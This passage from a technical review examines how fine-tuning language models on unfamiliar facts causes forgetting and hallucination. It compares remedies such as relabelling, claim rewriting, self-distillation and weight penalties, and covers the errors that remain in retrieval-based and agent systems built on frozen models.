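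The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of those answers belongs to an old fact, whereas the same countries appeared repeatedly in the experiment. It treats the keys as fixed during training, but the researchers found that they moved. In the middle layer, the vectors for held-out places drifted by about 5% in the first pass through the data (measured as one minus the cosine similarity). The drift stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11% with city-like names. The formula leaves out this extra drift, which is further evidence of interference.

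### New facts that surface in unrelated answers

In the equation for Milan, strengthening the new answer weakens the old one. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested for this kind of leakage with 1,320 short texts, many of them false or absurd. One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also applied "vermilion" to sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

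Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. For each text, they measured how many times more probable the keyword became in other sentences on the same theme. The effect was much weaker in sentences on other themes, so "vermilion" seldom spread from colours to jobs or countries. Overlapping keys would produce roughly this pattern.

The strongest predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was before training. Keywords that the model had given a probability below about one in a thousand in their original text tended to cause priming, and more probable ones mostly did not. The same pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, spaced twenty training batches apart, were enough to produce it. To test whether surprise was a cause, the researchers rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest effects to make the keyword less surprising. Priming then fell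 by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama.

Sun and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that makes a surprising word spread. One possible explanation is that the model needs larger changes to learn such a word. Raising a word's probability to one half takes about five times as large an increase in log-odds from 1 in 100,000 as from 1 in 10. Priming rose in step with how well the model had learned the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

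When they put the same texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from changing the weights. But a higher probability for "vermilion" is not always an error. The priming score is a ratio, so it can be large even when the word remains unlikely, and they did not count how many questions the models stopped answering correctly.

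### When the model attends less to the name

A model can also fail to recall an old fact because it makes less use of the name in the question. Attention layers set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. In the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the name helps the model retrieve what it has stored about Wallock, while the word "occupation" makes common answers such as "actor" more likely.

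Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, analysed this in a model with one attention layer and a prompt of two tokens, one for the subject and one for the type of question. Each training step changes the attention in proportion to

(usefulness of the subject token) − (usefulness of the question token),

where usefulness means how much the token's contribution favours the correct answer over the model's current predictions. If the model has stored the fact well, the subject is more useful and gains attention. If it has stored the fact poorly, the question token may be more useful, because it at least suggests a common answer. Attention then moves away from the subject. Since the same question token appears with every subject, this shift affects all questions of that type. The old facts are still in the weights, but they contribute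 less to the answer, and the weakly stored ones lose out first.

To test the idea in full-sized models, Ghosal and colleagues made two training sets from questions about countries, sports and occupations. Every answer in both sets was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". The questions in one set were about well-known subjects, and those in the other were about obscure ones. The test questions all had different answers, so a model could not score well by repeating the answers from training. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. In Llama-7B, training on obscure subjects also led to less attention to the names in the test questions.

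Because the answers in the two sets were the same, the difference must come from the subjects. The difference doesn't measure forgetting, though, because the untuned model scored only 20.1%. Both kinds of training raised accuracy, and some test questions may have been ones the model never answered correctly. The advice to train on the best-known facts also fits poorly with the results for PaLM 2-S, where half-known facts made the best training data. The two findings may be compatible, because Ghosal and colleagues sorted subjects by popularity, and the facts about the popular half may well have included many half-known ones.

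Dang and colleagues found a similar shift with their invented people. As the share of unknown facts of one kind rose, accuracy and attention to the person's name both fell, and both fell faster without the known facts. They then trained the model with a penalty for changing the output of its attention layers, which greatly reduced errors on the affected kind of question and on real questions from Wikidata.

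This supports a causal role for the attention layers, but it is weaker evidence that reduced attention to names lowers accuracy. With the penalty, accuracy on the Wikidata questions improved even though attention to the names in them fell further. The penalty limits every change in what the attention layers pass on, so some other change may have been lowering accuracy.

Dang and colleagues also studied how errors spread from one task to another. They trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as naming the field that a person's university subject belongs to, and tested it on versions of each task that kept or changed the wording and the meaning. Shared wording is the proportion of tokens that a version has in common with the original task.

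| Test task compared with the training task | Shared wording | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Changing the wording reduced the damage by 11 to 12 points, while changing the meaning reduced it by about 2 points at most. Even that small reduction may come from wording, because the tasks with a different meaning also shared fewer tokens with the original. In the experiment with Bergadena, only the place names in the questions varied. The two results are compatible, because new facts can do more damage when either the wording of the question or the name in it resembles something already stored in the model.

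### Attention layers or feed-forward layers

Zucchet and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and which many researchers believe hold much of a model's factual memory. In their small models, the attention patterns changed little while performance on the original invented people collapsed. They also found much the same collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers.

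An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues also supports this. When they trained only the feed-forward layers of Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the model learned 94% of the new facts and its accuracy on held-out facts ended at 78.2%, almost the same as the 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers, held-out accuracy was 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. So changing the attention weights is not harmful in itself, and a model can lose old facts even when those weights stay fixed. Attention patterns could still shift when only the feed-forward layers are trained, because the attention layers then receive different inputs.

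The form of the training data may explain part of the disagreement. Zucchet and colleagues used biographies in both stages of training, so the model could keep finding the name the way it had already learned to. Ghosal and Dang and their colleagues trained on statements and then on questions, so the model had to learn which parts of a question to use. If most examples in the question stage concern subjects the model has learned little about, it may learn to rely on the wrong parts.

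The identifiers are also a problem for the attention account. Under the one-layer analysis, a question about an unknown identifier should draw attention away from all subjects in the same kind of question, including real cities. Yet a million identifiers did very little damage. Known facts in the training data may have counteracted the shift, or a large model may adjust its attention separately for subjects that look like cities and subjects that don't. Either way, a general loss of attention to names can't be the main cause of forgetting in that experiment.

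### Facts that are hidden and facts that are gone

When a model gets a fact wrong, the fact may be gone from its weights or may only have become hard to retrieve. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old set of facts fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old facts and tested them on the other half, which the retraining could not have taught them. They conclude from the results that the knowledge had survived.

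Palit and colleagues found that a model can partly regain old facts during fine-tuning without being retrained on them. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only those of group B. Accuracy on group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as training continued, and then entered a slow, permanent decline. When the new people's answers resembled those of both groups, accuracy declined slowly without collapsing.

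The proposed explanation builds on the common part of the keys. Suppose group A comes from European towns, group B from American ones, and all the new people from American towns. The quickest way to reduce the training error is to push every answer towards American towns, including the answers for group A. The model still stores the European facts and can distinguish them, but American answers now score higher. Once the model has learned each new person's town, the general push is no longer necessary. Normalization rescales each vector to a fixed length, so the push leaves less room for the details that separate one person from another. Training therefore reverses most of the push. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the lasting decline.

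Two interventions support this explanation. Subtracting the common shift prevented the collapse in a model trained on invented biographies, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. A fall in accuracy early in fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model has permanently lost facts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on an artificial grammar. During fine-tuning, the models quickly stopped using certain rules in their own output, but they lost the ability to apply those rules to supplied text only after much longer training.

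The losses Kaplan and colleagues measured look more like the lasting kind. Their models' accuracy did not recover with further training, and the vectors for old places moved relative to each other instead of shifting together. But the researchers did not try to recover the lost answers, and they acknowledge that some facts may still be in the weights.

Retrieval problems are common in finished models too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model usually correctly answered each of four questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which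 band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. The gap between stored and known facts is partly due to how they were measured, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The study has no comparison from before fine-tuning, so it can't show that fine-tuning caused any of these failures. It does show that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact, which both the attention account and the work on hidden facts require.

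### Lost answers and guesses

Interference explains lost answers better than a habit of guessing does. A habit of guessing does not easily explain why the spelling of a new place's name would affect whether the model still gives Milan's location correctly. Interference also fits the earlier results for PaLM 2-S, in which learning unknown facts harmed performance more on the kinds of question used in training than on seven other kinds. Those results are weaker evidence than the results with identifiers, because a habit of guessing tied to the wording of the question would produce the same pattern.

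Kaplan and colleagues tested only places that the model had located correctly before fine-tuning, and gave it no examples of declining to answer, so their results provide little evidence about how it would treat a village it had never come across. Overlap with stored facts also doesn't explain the results of Kang and colleagues, whose models answered unfamiliar questions with whatever they had learned to say to other unfamiliar ones, including "I don't know".

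Some errors fit both explanations. When a model answers "actor" because it relies on the word "occupation" and neglects the name, it is guessing, but if it had stored the person's real occupation, it has also lost a correct answer. Weakly known facts are especially vulnerable because even a small shift towards common answers can outweigh them.

An experiment could separate the two effects by training a model on thousands of random identifiers and then asking it to locate real places, including some it couldn't locate before the training, while allowing "I don't know" as an answer. If both accounts are right, the model would still place Milan in Italy but would answer "I don't know" less often for the places it couldn't locate before. Nobody has yet reported such a test. Until someone does, the company with the part numbers can't assume that its training is safe just because the model's old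 knowledge is intact, since the model may also have become more likely to invent a description for a part that doesn't exist.

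## Ways to fine-tune without adding hallucinations, and their costs

Early stopping and filtering out unknown facts prevented most of the damage to PaLM 2-S, but neither method teaches a model many new facts or when to decline to answer. Other remedies change the training answers, limit how much training can alter the model, or adjust when the model sees familiar facts.

### Relabelling unknown facts

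Gekhman and colleagues took the dataset with equal numbers of Known and Unknown facts and replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model trained on this data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the true answers answered every question and got 43.0% right.

These two accuracy figures cover different sets of questions, so it is fairer to count every answer as a share of the whole test.

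| Training answer for Unknown facts | Stage | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| The true answer | Convergence | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling avoided about five errors for every correct answer it lost. If a correct answer earns one point, relabelling raises the total score when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.2 points.

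Accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8% until convergence, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that relabelling reduces the harm from long training. Relabelling does reduce the harm, but it doesn't eliminate it. The share of all questions answered correctly still fell by 1.9 points because the model declined to answer more often. Without relabelling, that share fell by 4.2 points.

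Some of the remaining errors may come from the examples that kept their answers. About a quarter of the Known facts are only WeaklyKnown, and training on those answers could still teach the model to guess sometimes.

Meta used a related method for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that this stage of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one and answer it several times. Llama 3 then graded its answers for correctness against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers had it write a refusal and used that as the training answer. The questions therefore cover material the model has read, and the method finds the parts it failed to retain. Developers' practices may have changed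 since 2024.

### Rewriting longer answers

Replacing a whole answer with "I don't know" makes sense when the answer is one name or date, but in a longer answer it would discard many known facts because of one unknown one. Recall Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues developed for their Open Assistant data, removes single claims instead. To find the unknown claims, the base model answers five questions about each factual claim, each question twice. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. The method always keeps opinions and inferences from the prompt.

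For example, one training answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy together, so the rewritten answer leaves out the figure. Another training answer correctly attributed a lyric to "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The base model attributed it to U2 every time, and the rewritten answer is a refusal.

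Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 of 39,853 factual claims and turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals. Most answers changed little, and half of those that did not become refusals kept at least 97% of their length.

Becker and colleagues compared this with three other ways of matching the training answers to the model's knowledge. FLAME, an earlier method, replaces the answer to a factual question with one generated by the base model, on the assumption that such answers stay within the model's knowledge. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answer, but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT starts from the original answer and cuts the claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 biographies, with WildHalu in the last column.

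| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported biography claims | Share supported | WildHalu share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

FLAME didn't help, probably because a base model's own answers contain false claims, and training on them teaches the model to keep making such claims. Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but UNIT may be more useful for someone who wants full answers. Based on the percentages, UNIT cut unsupported biography claims by about a third, from 9,000 to 6,100, and lost almost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims to about 2,000 but also lost half of the supported ones.

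### How much of the gain comes from refusals

The model trained on the original answers and the one trained with Recall Rewrite both wrote biographies of the same 248 people. For those people, the first model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography (48.5% true), while the second averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56.3% true). About 12 points of the 20-point rise in the table therefore come from declining to write about the other people, and about 8 come from more accurate biographies.

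Many of those refusals were sensible. The first model answered 248 of the 252 biography prompts that the second declined, and in 224 of these answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision.

The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects the results. When Becker and colleagues cut it from 302 to 100, the Recall Rewrite model declined only 66 biographies, and its share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%. It also made far fewer supported claims than UNIT. On WildHalu its share was 82.8%, still a little above UNIT's. So most of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies seems to come from its refusals, not from a better way of choosing which claims to remove.

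Training a model to refuse also makes it refuse when it shouldn't. In one test, half of the questions were unanswerable because they mentioned things that do not exist. Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate on these questions from 51% to 79%, but the published precision and recall figures imply that it also raised the rate on answerable questions from 24% to 47%. Accuracy at telling the two kinds apart rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%. Some of the extra refusals on answerable questions may still be right, because a small model will not know every answer.

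The model also became more cautious about requests that need no facts. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It had learned this from the training data, in which the rewriting step had turned some harmless answers into refusals. One training question was whether someone who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza. The original answer contained no unknown claims, but gpt-5-mini still replaced it with a refusal. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when the method has removed no claims. That would fix this case, but only 7 of the 302 unnecessary refusals were of this kind.

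The check on what the model knows also makes mistakes. For nearly a fifth of the claims it removed, the base model gave too few answers that gpt-5-mini accepted as confirming the claim, but none that contradicted it.

Rewriting the whole dataset cost about $44, or 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, rewriting 2.15 million examples, the size of Olmo's second SFT stage, would cost about $27,000, plus the computing needed to run the base model. Longer answers would cost more, and Becker and colleagues say that large datasets need a cheaper method. The dataset also has to be rewritten for each new base model, because each one has learned different facts.

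### Staying close to an earlier copy

None of these changes to the answers helps a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. For that purpose, Kaplan and colleagues kept the unknown facts in the training data and limited their side effects with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question-and-answer format. They then saved a copy, the teacher, and continued training the model on known and unknown facts together with the loss

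L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ τ² × average KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ).

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. The second term is a penalty, averaged over the tokens of the training examples, for predicting something different from the teacher. For a single token,

KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ) = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) log[p_teacher(v) / p_θ(v)],

where v runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the temperature τ makes both sets of probabilities sharper when it is below 1. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

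It may seem odd that a model can learn anything new while a penalty holds it to its old predictions. The simplest case is a single one-token answer with τ = 1. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the new answer the probability

(1 + λq) / (1 + λ),

where q is the teacher's probability for that answer. If the teacher gives Greece a 2% chance for the invented city of Bergadena and λ is 1, the best compromise is 51%. Greece becomes the model's first choice, and training has no reason to push it much further. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing towards 100%, with more side effects on places such as Milan.

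This also suggests a drawback, since a model that assigns a new fact a probability of 51% gives it reliably when it always chooses the most probable answer, but could often miss it when it samples answers at random. A real model shares its weights among many facts, so its probabilities may differ from this simple case.

In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts fell about 15 points from its peak with ordinary SFT, but only about 2 points with self-distillation. With self-distillation, the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% with ordinary SFT. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy finished at about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% with ordinary SFT. The smallest model also kept more of the facts it only half knew, finishing at 58% on MaybeKnown questions with self-distillation and 43% with ordinary SFT. Self-distillation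 made no difference on WeaklyKnown questions.

The results depend on when the teacher is copied from the model. When the teacher was the base model before fine-tuning, the student learned new facts more slowly and had lower held-out accuracy than with any other teacher tested. Copying the teacher too late also gives worse results, because by then the model has begun to forget old facts. A stronger penalty protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones.

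Kaplan and colleagues also tested which predictions the penalty has to cover, using the 10,000 invented city-like names from the interference experiments. Applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as the full penalty, reducing forgetting from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting. The penalty apparently works by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

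*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), from a Tencent team, uses a penalty differently, to make the model less confident about doubtful facts in the training answers. Each sentence of an answer has a risk score for how poorly supported its facts are, and it inherits the risk of earlier sentences it depends on. The loss includes a term that lowers the model's confidence in the factual words of risky sentences. This term applies only if the training word would still be the model's first choice after the intended correction, to avoid steering the model towards some other answer.

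Because that safeguard requires the word to remain the first choice, the penalty never applies to sentences with the highest possible risk, where the intended correction would reduce the word's probability to zero. Xu and colleagues report better average scores on factual tests with little loss of general ability, as long as the penalty is weak. But their versions of PopQA and TriviaQA supplied the model with retrieved passages, so those scores are little evidence of whether the model remembers facts on its own.

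### Limiting changes to the weights

Self-distillation limits changes in the model's predictions, while more traditional methods limit changes in its weights. Kaplan and colleagues compared several of these traditional methods on the same mixture of known and unknown facts. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. An L2 penalty pulls them towards their values in an earlier copy of the model, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this more strongly for weights that seem important to known facts. The table shows each method at its best setting.

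| Method | Accuracy on held-out facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

LoRA and the penalties on weights helped, but much less than self-distillation, and making them stronger didn't solve the problem. With a stronger penalty, EWC reached 86.9% on the held-out facts, but the model learned only 44% of the new ones. This is probably because these methods limit how much the weights change, regardless of which answers that alters. EWC was also at a disadvantage because the proper version needs data from the original training, so Kaplan and colleagues had to estimate which weights were important from a sample of known facts.

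Training only the attention layers protected the old facts best, because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the format, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. When Kaplan and colleagues trained other parts of the model, held-out accuracy fell as the model learned more new facts. Training one part of the feed-forward layers taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 91.8%, while training another part taught it 24.2% and left accuracy at 88.3%.

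This remedy may also depend on model size. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting. Preventing it required training just one of the weight matrices in each attention layer. A developer who freezes part of a model should therefore test the model on known facts before and after training, because the choice of layers may not protect them.

### Adding known facts at the right time

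The order of the training data can also matter. Dang and colleagues tested KnownPatch, a method that saves some known facts for the end of training. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B first only on facts about unknown people, then on known facts, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained one model on the same data in random order and another on known facts only.

Finishing with known facts worked better than mixing them in. With a 20% share, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of the model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real Wikidata questions was slightly higher. Even 5% gave much better results than the shuffled data. The known facts helped when they left out one kind of fact, such as birth years, so that the model had seen birth years only for unknown people.

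The test people did not appear in the late training data, so the model can't have relearned their birth years or universities from it. Those facts must still have been in the weights. This supports the idea that some lost answers are only hard to retrieve. The model's attention to people's names also recovered along with its accuracy. KnownPatch may do less for facts that interference has damaged.

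It is also unclear how well the model retains the new facts after the last stage. The main experiments used three passes over the data, while Dang and colleagues describe twenty as enough to learn most of the unknown facts. After three passes, the model may have learned too few new facts to show how much the final training on old facts makes it forget.

Another approach adds facts in order of difficulty. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) first trained Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts and then sorted the whole training set again. Some facts that the model had not trained on had become easier for it. Of 25,986 WeaklyKnown facts, 4,889 were now MaybeKnown and another 3,091 were HighlyKnown. In the second stage, they trained the model on all the facts that were now MaybeKnown, plus a sample of HighlyKnown facts to prevent forgetting. According to the paper's abstract, this increased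 the knowledge the model gained by 24%.

This method does little for entirely new facts. Only 2,459 of the 71,855 Unknown facts moved into the top two categories after the first stage, and some of those moves may be chance, because a fact can change category when the same model answers again. The first stage also did some harm, as about 21% of the HighlyKnown facts dropped to a lower category. This figure isn't directly comparable to the PaLM 2-S result, in which training on MaybeKnown facts barely reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown ones, because here a fact drops out of HighlyKnown if the model gets it wrong under any one of ten prompts.

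### The remedies on ordinary instructions

Most of these tests used lists of short facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation and attention-only training on the Alpaca instructions. Neither method required sorting the facts in the training data first, so both are easier to apply than relabelling or rewriting. The table gives results on the same two tests as before, the 229 HighlyKnown questions (after five passes) and the 200 comparisons with reference replies (after four).

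| Training | Accuracy on known facts | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The model trained with self-distillation answered 13 more factual questions correctly than the one trained with ordinary SFT, and followed instructions about equally well. The model with attention-only training got two more questions right than the self-distilled model, which is no real difference. It won fewer comparisons after its fourth training pass, but had won 50.3% after its second. With only 200 prompts, a gap of three points could easily be due to chance, and the base model's score ranged from 37.8% to 39.8% in three runs of the same test.

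These results are encouraging because the methods worked without any special tuning. But they come from one small model and a few hundred questions, and the factual questions covered only things the base model knew well. The results show that the model forgot less, but not whether either method makes a model less likely to invent an answer about something it never knew.

### Choosing a remedy

New hallucinations are easiest to avoid when a developer only wants to teach a format or house style, because the training answers can be limited to facts the model already knows. They need to include some facts the model only half knows, since training on the best-known facts alone makes weakly stored ones harder to recall. If removing unfamiliar facts is impractical, as in a large archive of customer emails, self-distillation or training only a small part of the attention layers is a reasonable substitute.

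Self-distillation has the best evidence so far as a way to add facts to the weights. Mixing in facts of the same kind that the model already knows should also help, and saving some of them for the end of training may help more. The developer should first consider whether the new facts need to be in the weights, because a retrieval system can supply them in the prompt.

If a developer wants a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer, the training data need examples of declining questions that particular model can't answer. Relabelling suits short answers, and Recall Rewrite suits longer ones. The developer also has to choose how cautious the model should be, and should test it on questions it can answer as well as those it can't, because counting only the errors avoided would favour a model that refuses everything.

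Some projects have more than one of these aims. The museum that fine-tunes a model on its catalogue wants it to learn the catalogue, keep its general knowledge and report when an object is missing from the collection. Self-distillation and relabelling might conflict here. If the teacher was trained only to give answers, the penalty will pull the model back towards answering whenever the training answer is "I don't know". Including some refusals in the teacher's first pass might solve this, but none of these experiments combined the two methods.

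## How systems adapt a frozen model, and which errors remain

The museum could also leave the model's weights unchanged and search the catalogue whenever someone asks a question. Suppose a visitor asks who gave the museum its brass astrolabe and whether it is on display today. The catalogue lists Ellen Marsh as the donor, and a separate database shows that the astrolabe is on loan until March. A typical frozen system would answer in six steps.

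| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The visitor's question and the museum's standing instructions | A prompt, perhaps with the question reworded | The rewording drops the word "brass" |
| Retrieval | The question | The catalogue passages that match it best | The search finds a different astrolabe |
| Drafting | The prompt and the passages | A draft that names the donor | The model names an earlier owner from the same entry |
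| Tool use | The astrolabe's catalogue number | Its loan status | The model enters the wrong number, or reads an error message as "not on loan" |
| Checking | The draft, the passages and the loan status | A verdict on each claim | The checker approves a false claim or rejects a true one |
| Answer or abstain | The verdicts | The donor's name and the return date, or "I couldn't find this" | The system answers despite a failed check, or declines when the catalogue had the answer |

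### Finding and reading the documents

A program first cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector. When someone asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program finds the passages with the most similar vectors. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) fetched the 20 closest passages, had a second model score each one against the question, and put the best four in the prompt, so the right passage never reached the answering model if it ranked fifth or lower.

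Retrieval only partly moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, because models don't always follow the passage they are given. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) argues for this shift on the grounds that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. In *TokenMem*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights. Supplying a relevant passage raised their accuracy on news questions from 40–51% to 92–97%. But when the passage supported a false answer that conflicted with what the models had learned, they followed it in only 19–33% of cases on science questions and 45–61% on medical ones.

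Ignoring a false passage is often right, especially in a system that searches the open web. But a hospital that has just revised its advice on a drug needs the model to follow the new text, and a model that tends to ignore passages that contradict its training could give the old advice instead.

A model may also answer when the passages don't contain the answer. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares several ways of tuning a model for retrieval, using a set of prompts half of which the model should decline. One version declined 23% of the prompts and had a hallucination rate of 57%, while another declined 47% and had a rate of 3.6%. But declining often is not enough, since a third version declined 67% and still had a rate of 44%. It must have declined many prompts it should have answered.

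### Using tools and checking the result

An agent, a system that plans its own steps and calls tools, has more ways to go wrong. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) identifies seventeen causes. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on three types of error: an agent may invent a premise and act on it, call a tool with the wrong name or input, or misread what the tool returns. In the museum's case, it might assume that the astrolabe is on display, look up another object's number, or overlook the return date. A program that only checks whether the command is valid would probably miss all three.

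Qiu and colleagues inserted such errors into records of real agents' work and asked 14 models whether each record contained one. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate in Chinese, at 64.6%. Two models scored exactly 50% in Chinese, the score a model would get on a balanced test by always giving the same verdict. Checking ordinary text for false facts was easier, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 85%. Inserted errors may differ from natural ones, although the models' scores on the two were strongly correlated.

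A checker of this quality would be hard to use. Suppose it catches 72% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 28% of good ones, and 50 runs in 1,000 are faulty. It would flag 36 faulty runs and 266 good ones.

Searching the web helped five Qwen3 models find factual errors, generally more than reasoning before giving a verdict did. Fine-tuning two of these models on 5,000 pairs of correct and faulty examples also raised their scores on the same benchmark. On other test sets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Training a checker on one kind of error may not prepare it for others.

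Checks matter because small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% reliability per step, a 50-step task has about a 36% chance of success (0.98⁵⁰). For a 90% chance, each step would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

Errors often cluster in the hardest tasks instead of occurring independently at each step, so more of the other tasks are free of errors than the formula suggests. A system can also recover from some mistakes. If a check catches 70% of errors and the system repeats the failed step once, the error rate per step falls from 2% to about 0.63%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to 73%. This calculation ignores false alarms, which take extra time and can lead the system to replace a correct result with a wrong one.

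### What freezing guarantees

If the weights θ don't change, neither does the probability p_θ(y | x) that the model gives to an answer y after any prompt x. Building a system around the frozen model therefore can't make new facts interfere with old ones or train the model to guess. But the model also keeps all its existing errors, including any tendency to invent citations when a prompt asks for them. If another company hosts the model, that company may still change it.

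However, a frozen system rarely sends the model the original prompt x alone. It usually adds documents d, so the answer comes from p_θ(y | d, x). This distribution can favour a wrong answer even when p_θ(y | x) favoured the right one, so a frozen system can also lose correct answers. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), adding retrieved documents raised the average score of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 22.0 to 28.0, but lowered its score on one set of comparison questions from 43 to 30.

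When retrieved examples make a frozen model less accurate, the builder can leave them out of some prompts. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026) describes a system that sorts messages sent during disasters. Adding retrieved examples to every prompt lowered the untuned model's accuracy by 3.6 to 4.8 points, while adding them to only 43% of prompts raised it by 7.4 points. By contrast, undoing damage from fine-tuning means restoring the earlier weights, which also removes whatever the model gained.

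### Retrieval against fine-tuning for new facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues wrote 910 multiple-choice questions for an early comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). The questions covered events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The researchers either let a model retrieve passages from Wikipedia articles about the events or continued its pre-training on those articles. Yang and colleagues later used a similar design for events in 2024 and also tried SFT on questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

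| Events | Model | Unchanged | With retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 58.8 | – |
| 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 39.2 | – |
| 2023 | Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 56.6 | – |
| 2024 | Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 81.3 |
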